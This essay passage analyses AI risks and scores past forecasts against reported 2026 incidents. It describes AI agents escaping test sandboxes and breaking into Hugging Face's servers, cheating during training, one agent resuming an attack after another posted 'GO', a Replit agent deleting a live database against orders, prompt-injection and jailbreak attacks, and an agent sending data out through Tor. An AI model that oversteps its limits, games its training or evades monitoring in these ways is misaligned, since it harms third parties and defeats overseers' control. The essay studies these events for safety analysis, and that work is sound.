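The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, gives misuse far more prominence than hijacking. It reports that people use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, and that criminals and state-linked attackers use it in their cyber operations. It describes prompt injection in a short box within a section on reliability. The experts considered only evidence published before December 2025, which excluded the attacks on Cline and Binance. They also warn that there is limited systematic data on how common and severe AI-assisted crime is.

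Much of this misuse doesn't require the AI to be connected to other systems. A fraudster can copy a chatbot's letter into an email by hand. A fair comparison with hijacking should include only misuse in which the AI acts through tools.

The best-known case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Hackers whom the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code to do most of the work of attacking about 30 organisations, and they broke into a few. This was misuse because the hackers ran the agent themselves. Nakibly and Babo found attacks in 32 repositories over about a year, and this single campaign had about as many targets, with confirmed victims among them.

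OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 with no human directing them, so the safety report's view of such operations is out of date. TechInformed summed up that view in a headline: AI still could not run reliable cyberattacks from start to finish without humans.

### Accident and escape

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live company database, even though its user, the investor Jason Lemkin, had told it not to change anything. Lemkin later recovered the data. No outsider was involved, and nothing suggests that the agent was pursuing a goal of its own.

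The case appears in an audit in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026). The audit covers 22 documented incidents, from January 2025 to September 2026, in which agents acted or tried to act beyond their approved limits. This definition includes both accidents and escapes. Twelve of the incidents happened in evaluations and six in internal tests. Three more began in training or evaluation environments and reached public services. The Replit deletion was the only one from ordinary use.

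Bouke accepted an incident only if there was a primary source, such as a report by the developer, an evaluator or a government body. This favors laboratory incidents, because developers keep detailed records of their own tests, while a customer whose agent deletes the wrong folder usually writes no report. The list therefore isn't good evidence that agents overstep mainly in laboratories. It omits, for example, the deletion of Summer Yue's email, which was widely covered in the press.

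Accidents are probably the most common of the four dangers, because they need neither an attacker nor an unusual model. They can happen to anyone who lets an agent change files. The evidence is indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists financial losses among the documented harms from AI errors and warns that agents' mistakes can do damage before a person can step in, but it gives no rate.

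Escapes are much rarer in the public record, and almost all known cases come from developers' own systems. They can still be damaging. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. OpenAI also delayed some of its most advanced training runs afterwards. These accounts don't include a monetary figure for either company's costs.

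### Why the counts are skewed

Researchers have good reasons to look for prompt injection, because finding it in a famous product brings publicity, customers for a security company, and sometimes a payment from the developer. Google, for example, rewards people who report weaknesses in its AI. Someone who documents an agent's ordinary mistake can expect much less. The flaws are real, but this difference in rewards inflates hijacking's lead in the count of flaws.

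Underreporting by victims, on the other hand, lowers the figures. A company that has lost data through its own AI assistant may prefer to keep quiet, or may not know. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had contacted about its models' intrusions had noticed them. A well-made injection such as EchoLeak is at least as hard to spot.

Public incident databases have these gaps too, because they depend on what others publish. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the Hugging Face attack, based on 12 reports. A simple count of entries gives that attack the same weight as a chatbot's embarrassing answer and omits intrusions that nobody discovered. The OECD's monitor, which has the entry on Yue's email, is based on news coverage, so it is more likely to include events that make a good story.

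Nearly everything known about escapes depends on the laboratories, which decide which tests to run, which records to search and what to release. Anthropic began searching its old test runs because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and Axios reports that Meta also acknowledged a case in the following weeks. Part of the sudden rise in known escapes in summer 2026 therefore reflects several companies looking at once. Disclosure can also be slow. In one of Bouke's cases, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics site on 18 June. OpenAI detected this on 11 August and disclosed it on 24 September.

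### Which danger comes first

| What is counted | Ranking the evidence supports | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found by researchers | Hijacking first | Firm, though researchers look hardest for it |
| Attempts in the wild | Misuse probably ahead of hijacking, if planted text meant only to deter scrapers is left out | Weak, because nobody has measured both in the same way |
| Harmful events that happened | Accident probably first, then misuse, with hijacking and escape well behind | Weak, because most accidents go unreported |
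| Confirmed losses of money | Hijacking first if the Binance theft counts; otherwise no clear leader | Depends on a single case |

The count of attempts excludes accidents because they are unintentional. Escapes are also hard to include, because the known escape attempts come from tests that were often built to provoke hacking.

The ranking by money depends on the $6.3 billion stolen from Binance. Attributing just 1 percent of that to the abused AI tool would put losses from hijacking at $63 million. The damage reported in the other cases, such as stolen tokens in the Nx attack and spying on organisations in the campaign that Anthropic uncovered, cannot fairly be converted into dollars.

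There is no fair way to choose the percentage for Binance either, because the AI tool was only one step in the theft and the thieves may have had another way in. Even the highest estimate would not make prompt injection the most costly danger, because there is no evidence that planted text played any part.

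## How well the forecasts did

Some claims made by writers who feared escape have come true, while others concern AI far more capable than the models that escaped in 2026. Security researchers and people who expected little trouble from an AI's own aims also made predictions.

The comparison should include two predictions by doubters. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a system that took its orders too literally would fail in low-stakes trials, and that developers would then redesign it. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares recall unnamed sceptics saying around 2010 that nobody would be dumb enough to give an advanced AI much freedom.

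| Prediction | Who made it | Condition | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some AI systems will try to get past their limits unasked | Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016 | Broad abilities at or above human level | OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026 | Borne out |
| They will exploit flaws in their containers | Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016 | As above | The agents used unknown flaws in a software store | Borne out |
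| Some will behave well only while under test | Bostrom, 2014 | The system hides hostile aims | Suspecting a test changes some models' choices, for better or worse | Partly borne out; the hostile version is untested |
| People will want to use AI too much to keep it sealed | Chalmers, 2010 | None | Companies connected models to the web, email and code | Borne out |
| Nobody will give advanced AI much freedom | Sceptics recalled by Yudkowsky and Soares | None | As above | Contradicted |
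| An AI could talk a determined gatekeeper into releasing it | Yudkowsky, 2002 | Intelligence well beyond human | No gatekeeper is known to have faced such an AI | Untested |
| Any useful channel is wide enough for escape | Chalmers, 2010 | Superintelligence | Weaker agents got out through a channel for installing software | Untested, with one case in its favour |
| An escaped AI will defeat attempts to stop it | Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Superintelligence | OpenAI stopped its much weaker agents | Untested |
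| Attacks on AI systems will grow more common | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Within five years | Prompt injection became public in September 2022 | Borne out, but they missed the mechanism |
| Attackers will target AI assistants by email | Greshake and colleagues, 2023 | Assistants that read mail | Researchers hijacked Microsoft 365 Copilot this way, with no known victims | Borne out in demonstrations only |
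| Larger models will obey planted commands more readily | Greshake and colleagues, 2023 | None | Some newer, more capable models resist far better | Contradicted as a general rule |
| Over-literal systems will fail low-stakes trials, and developers will redesign them | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Ordinary commercial adoption | OpenAI withdrew its main culprit, but only after the trial had harmed another company | Partly borne out |

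### Why the early texts cannot have an accuracy score

A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 90 percent to an event that happened scores 0.01, and someone who gave 50 percent scores 0.25. Averaged over many questions, the scores show who forecasts well.

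Scoring a forecast requires a probability, a deadline and agreement on what counts as the event. The 2018 report on malicious use gave a deadline for its prediction that attacks would become more common, but no probability. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.16 if we read "will" as 60 percent and 0.0025, or 64 times better, if we read it as 95 percent. We can't tell from the text which reading is right.

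Most of the containment writers gave no deadline either, so a prediction that AI systems will one day try to break out can't be proved wrong, though it may come true. There is no outcome to compare with Chalmers's "almost certainly", which sounds like a probability but applies only to a superintelligence that wants to escape.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe are only personal judgments. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck, but AI risk has neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. That is a reason to be wary of basing policy on these probabilities, but people can still score them afterwards against what happened.

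Counting the rows in the table would not give a fair score either. Someone else could divide the same texts into more or fewer claims, and the outcomes in five of the twelve rows come from a single event, the Hugging Face attack.

### Did the forecasters imagine the wrong danger?

One criticism of the escape writers is that they pictured a lone superhuman agent and overlooked weak, widely used systems among people with bad intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to this view. They think the idea of superintelligence has distracted people from power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which humans have always increased with tools. They worry more about people who use AI for their own ends. They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative risk they discuss, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers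 briefly gave a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth, until more measurements settled the question.

Their main example of a malicious user is a phisher, so their essay forecasts misuse better than it forecasts hijacking. But the criticism fits the early texts, which said very little about outsiders. The models that people first hijacked in 2022 were also far too weak to interest anyone writing about superintelligence.

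Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) tells readers to forget the timelines for superintelligence, since current models were already getting past their guardrails and had compromised real infrastructure. On this evidence, escape did not require a superintelligence. Writers who warned of escape had overestimated how capable a system would have to be, so they worried too little about weaker ones. Chalmers, for instance, expected isolation to contain near-human systems for a while.

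The Hugging Face attack also counts against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They expected that agents trained by reinforcement learning to maximise a single score over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind its main model, and that training then reinforced it. This may have contributed to the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about low-stakes trials also assumes that a trial stays low-stakes when a system misbehaves in it, but the agents in this attack left their trial.

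They were right that a developer would react. OpenAI withdrew the model and put its largest planned training run on hold. The attack also doesn't contradict what they said about misalignment, because they called only catastrophic misalignment speculative and the attack was not a catastrophe. A 2026 reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which might explain its readership but is not an argument against its content.

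### Has anyone tested the escape forecast?

Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that their forecast was about AI much stronger than the models of 2026. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* they imagine an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice, who is meant to build miraculous technology from its designs. They argue that Alice would have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, so the AI could in effect already act in the world through her. They stress that this argument doesn't depend on the AI manipulating her. The argument is weaker for answers that people can check without understanding how the AI found them, such as a mathematical proof that a simple program can verify.

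No published incident resembles Alice's situation, so that claim remains untested. The forecast's claims about breaking limits and exploiting flaws did not require a superintelligence, and they have been tested.

Another problem with a forecast that concerns only some future system is that its supporters may count every break-out as confirmation and dismiss every harmless ending as too early to matter. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of the opposite mistake, treating a mild first incident as a sign that the danger is small. Alexander compares this to a patient who is told about an early cancer, notices only a slight cough and decides the disease can't be serious.

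The analogy assumes that we know how the illness develops. Doctors have learned this about cancer from many earlier patients, but nobody has such a record for AI. An event is strong evidence for a claim if it is much more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A break-out nobody ordered is far more likely if models sometimes exceed their limits unasked than if they never do, so it is strong evidence that they sometimes do. But the break-out and OpenAI's success in stopping its agents are both about equally likely whether or not a future superintelligence could overpower humanity, so neither should change anyone's mind much about that later danger.

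Alexander adds that a real superintelligence would try to give no warning. If he is right, the most frightening part of the forecast cannot be tested safely. Persuasion is easier to study. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. Yudkowsky expects nearly the opposite. Narayanan and Kapoor object to experiments in which the subject loses little, such as a £20 bonus that goes to charity. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's first two AI-box games, which were played for small sums.

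### Do hijacking and escape have a common cause?

Both dangers can be described as developers' inability to reliably control whose aims a system serves. ROME's developers acted on something like this view when they trained their agent against temptations and planted instructions together. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four kinds of misalignment behind the Hugging Face attack. The others were cheating, refusing to give up on tasks that seemed impossible, and unauthorised communication.

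OpenAI has also reported that some models in training subverted themselves through the summaries that agents write to continue working when their context window is nearly full. Willison, who highlighted the case in 2026, calls the results "self-generated prompt injections", since the text works like a command planted by an outsider but was written by the model itself.

These cases show that the two dangers can share a mechanism, but not that they have the same origin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains how a model can acquire the wrong aim with no outsider involved. Developers may reward something that only roughly matches what they want, or the model may draw the wrong lesson from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, an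 error that training it to ignore outsiders would not have prevented.

Unlike the agent in the coin experiment, which was wrong about what to do, the bookkeeper's assistant could have exactly the aims its developer intended, above all to carry out the bookkeeper's wishes. It could still forward the payroll if it mistook a stranger's instruction for hers.

One exchange in the Hugging Face attack shows both errors. One agent stopped on ethical grounds, then continued when another agent posted "GO". Training agents to distrust such messages, as OpenAI now does, might have kept the first agent out of the attack. It would not have stopped the second agent, which no outsider had told to attack anyone.

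Anthropic's test results are compatible with the two problems having a common cause. Mythos 5 did badly in both the July browser test and the weakened sandbox, and Opus 5.5 did much better on both problems. But Anthropic had been working on both, so the results could have improved without the problems being connected. A better experiment would train a model against only one problem and measure whether the other also improves.

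Lessons about planted text seem unlikely to correct a model's own aims, since they may not reliably carry over even to other planted text. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

The idea of a common failure applies much better to the software around the model. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "least privilege", the rule that each part of a system gets only the access it needs, along with designs that let people reverse an agent's actions. They expect defences against misuse to protect against misaligned systems as well. An assistant that cannot send mail outside the firm will not leak the payroll by email, whether the idea came from a stranger or the model. OpenAI's test agents broke out from the internal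 store, which they could reach because OpenAI let them install software from it. Jason Keirstead, a security executive, told The Stack that this access was "entirely unnecessary".

Permission limits protect better against hijacking than against escape. Planted text usually gets an agent to misuse access it already has, so taking away that access ends the problem. An agent trying to escape may look for a way to regain access. In July OpenAI blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were back on the internet the day the rebuilt store appeared.

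### Were the security researchers right and ignored?

Willison has warned about prompt injection since 2022 and thinks the industry responded too slowly. In RedMonk's *Simon Willison on Industry’s Tardy Response to the AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, he says people often confuse moderation, which stops a model from saying offensive things, with security, which stops an attacker from using the model to leak private data.

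His record is good, and so is that of Greshake and colleagues, who expected email attacks on an assistant they could not yet test. Researchers keep finding such flaws. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Criminals are now developing tools for indirect prompt injection, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

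However, Willison and Greshake had an easier job than containment writers such as Chalmers and Bostrom, who were writing about machines that did not exist. Willison and Greshake were working out the consequences of a flaw that anyone could reproduce in an afternoon.

The forecasts about hijacking were not entirely right either. Willison's series *Prompt injection* includes a post called "You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI". That is still true if solving means stopping every attack. But in one test, Anthropic's AI filters stopped nearly all the attacks that worked on an unprotected Opus 4.8, so a developer who skipped filters because of the title would have made a serious mistake.

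Other companies could not act on the first warning because Preamble, which found the flaw first, decided not to publish its method and filed for patents on a remedy. The flaw was public from September 2022, and OpenAI and Microsoft did not ignore it. OpenAI named the problem when it launched plugins, and Microsoft repaired the flaws that researchers reported. Both companies still went ahead, because people wanted assistants that could read their email.

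People who warned about escape had no more success. The Financial Times, as quoted by The Stack, reported that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident". OpenAI admits that one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what this meant.

### Would anyone have said so beforehand?

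After something happens, people tend to think it was easier to predict than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. On 6 August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, an analysis of the summer's incidents. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the Hugging Face attack "should have been the most bog-standard possible expectation".

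The escape forecast does well when checked against what people wrote earlier. In 2016 Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy described a program breaking out of a video game and called for secure containers before anyone ran tests. The warning to OpenAI also came before the attack, if the Financial Times is right. Fortune (2026) also reports that when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, the model cheated so often that METR could not confidently assess its abilities.

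Other apparent successes are weaker. Yampolskiy's sentence about a "cognitive virus" appeared in a taxonomy meant to cover every route to dangerous AI. Such a list is almost bound to include whatever happens, and it gave readers in 2015 no reason to prepare for this route more than the others. The institute's analysis places the incidents at level 2 of its own scale for loss of control. This classification is useful, but a forecast would have had to specify in advance which level to expect and when.

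Forecasters can also remember selectively. On the *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* page, Yudkowsky mentions winning one of his AI-box games but not losing two others.

People who expect an event may still be wrong about its details. Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, called the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack "almost certainly GPT-6". Alexander had guessed the same, and acknowledged his error when OpenAI said the model was a research prototype never meant for release.

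The security researchers' forecasts also look better in hindsight than they were. Prompt injection now looks obviously similar to SQL injection, but *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by 26 authors that tried to foresee attacks on AI, does not mention it.

### Did precautions keep escapes rare?

If developers isolated and monitored their models because of warnings about escape, those warnings are part of the reason few models escaped. It would then be unfair to count the small number of escapes as evidence against the forecasters.

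The known cases fit this explanation, since most occurred where developers had removed their usual safeguards. Schneier points out that OpenAI ran its models without the filters that would have stopped them from attacking other systems. Anthropic thinks the safeguards on its public models would have blocked Claude's intrusions. It regards those cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* counts them as escapes.

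These tests also differed from ordinary use in other ways. The models had orders to hack something, and OpenAI's test included many tasks that none of its models had ever solved. The choice of model mattered too. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes the UK AI Security Institute's finding that agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Because of these differences, comparing the tests with ordinary use cannot isolate the effect of safeguards.

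OpenAI's repeat of the hacking exercises with ChatGPT's software and instructions is better evidence because the task stayed the same. The improvement was more than 100-fold in some cases, which suggests that safeguards can make a large difference. But a 100-fold reduction would not by itself make escapes rare if customers ran 100 times as many tasks of the same kind.

Some experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that OpenAI was wrongly blaming the technology. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, similarly blames the companies' weak controls, comparing the incidents to a virus leaking from a laboratory. TheZvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, replies that a badly configured sandbox cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI kept repairing it and the model kept finding new ways out. Both explanations can be right, since a stricter sandbox would have given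 the agents fewer openings, and less persistent agents would not have found the ones that remained.

The forecasters' share of the credit for the precautions is hard to establish. Programmers were using sandboxes against ordinary malware long before anyone feared an AI would escape. The escape literature had more influence on tests for dangerous abilities. When OpenAI's researchers proposed tripwire tests for web-connected models in 2021, they cited Bostrom. Such tests have become a danger themselves. Willison, quoted by Fowler, calls testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks "a spectacularly risky business".

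The AI Security Institute's own incident shows how monitoring outgoing data can help stop an agent. On the morning of 28 July 2026, the institute's monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. They ended every run within an hour of the alert. But the institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison, dates the start of the unauthorised activity to 25 July, three days before the alert.
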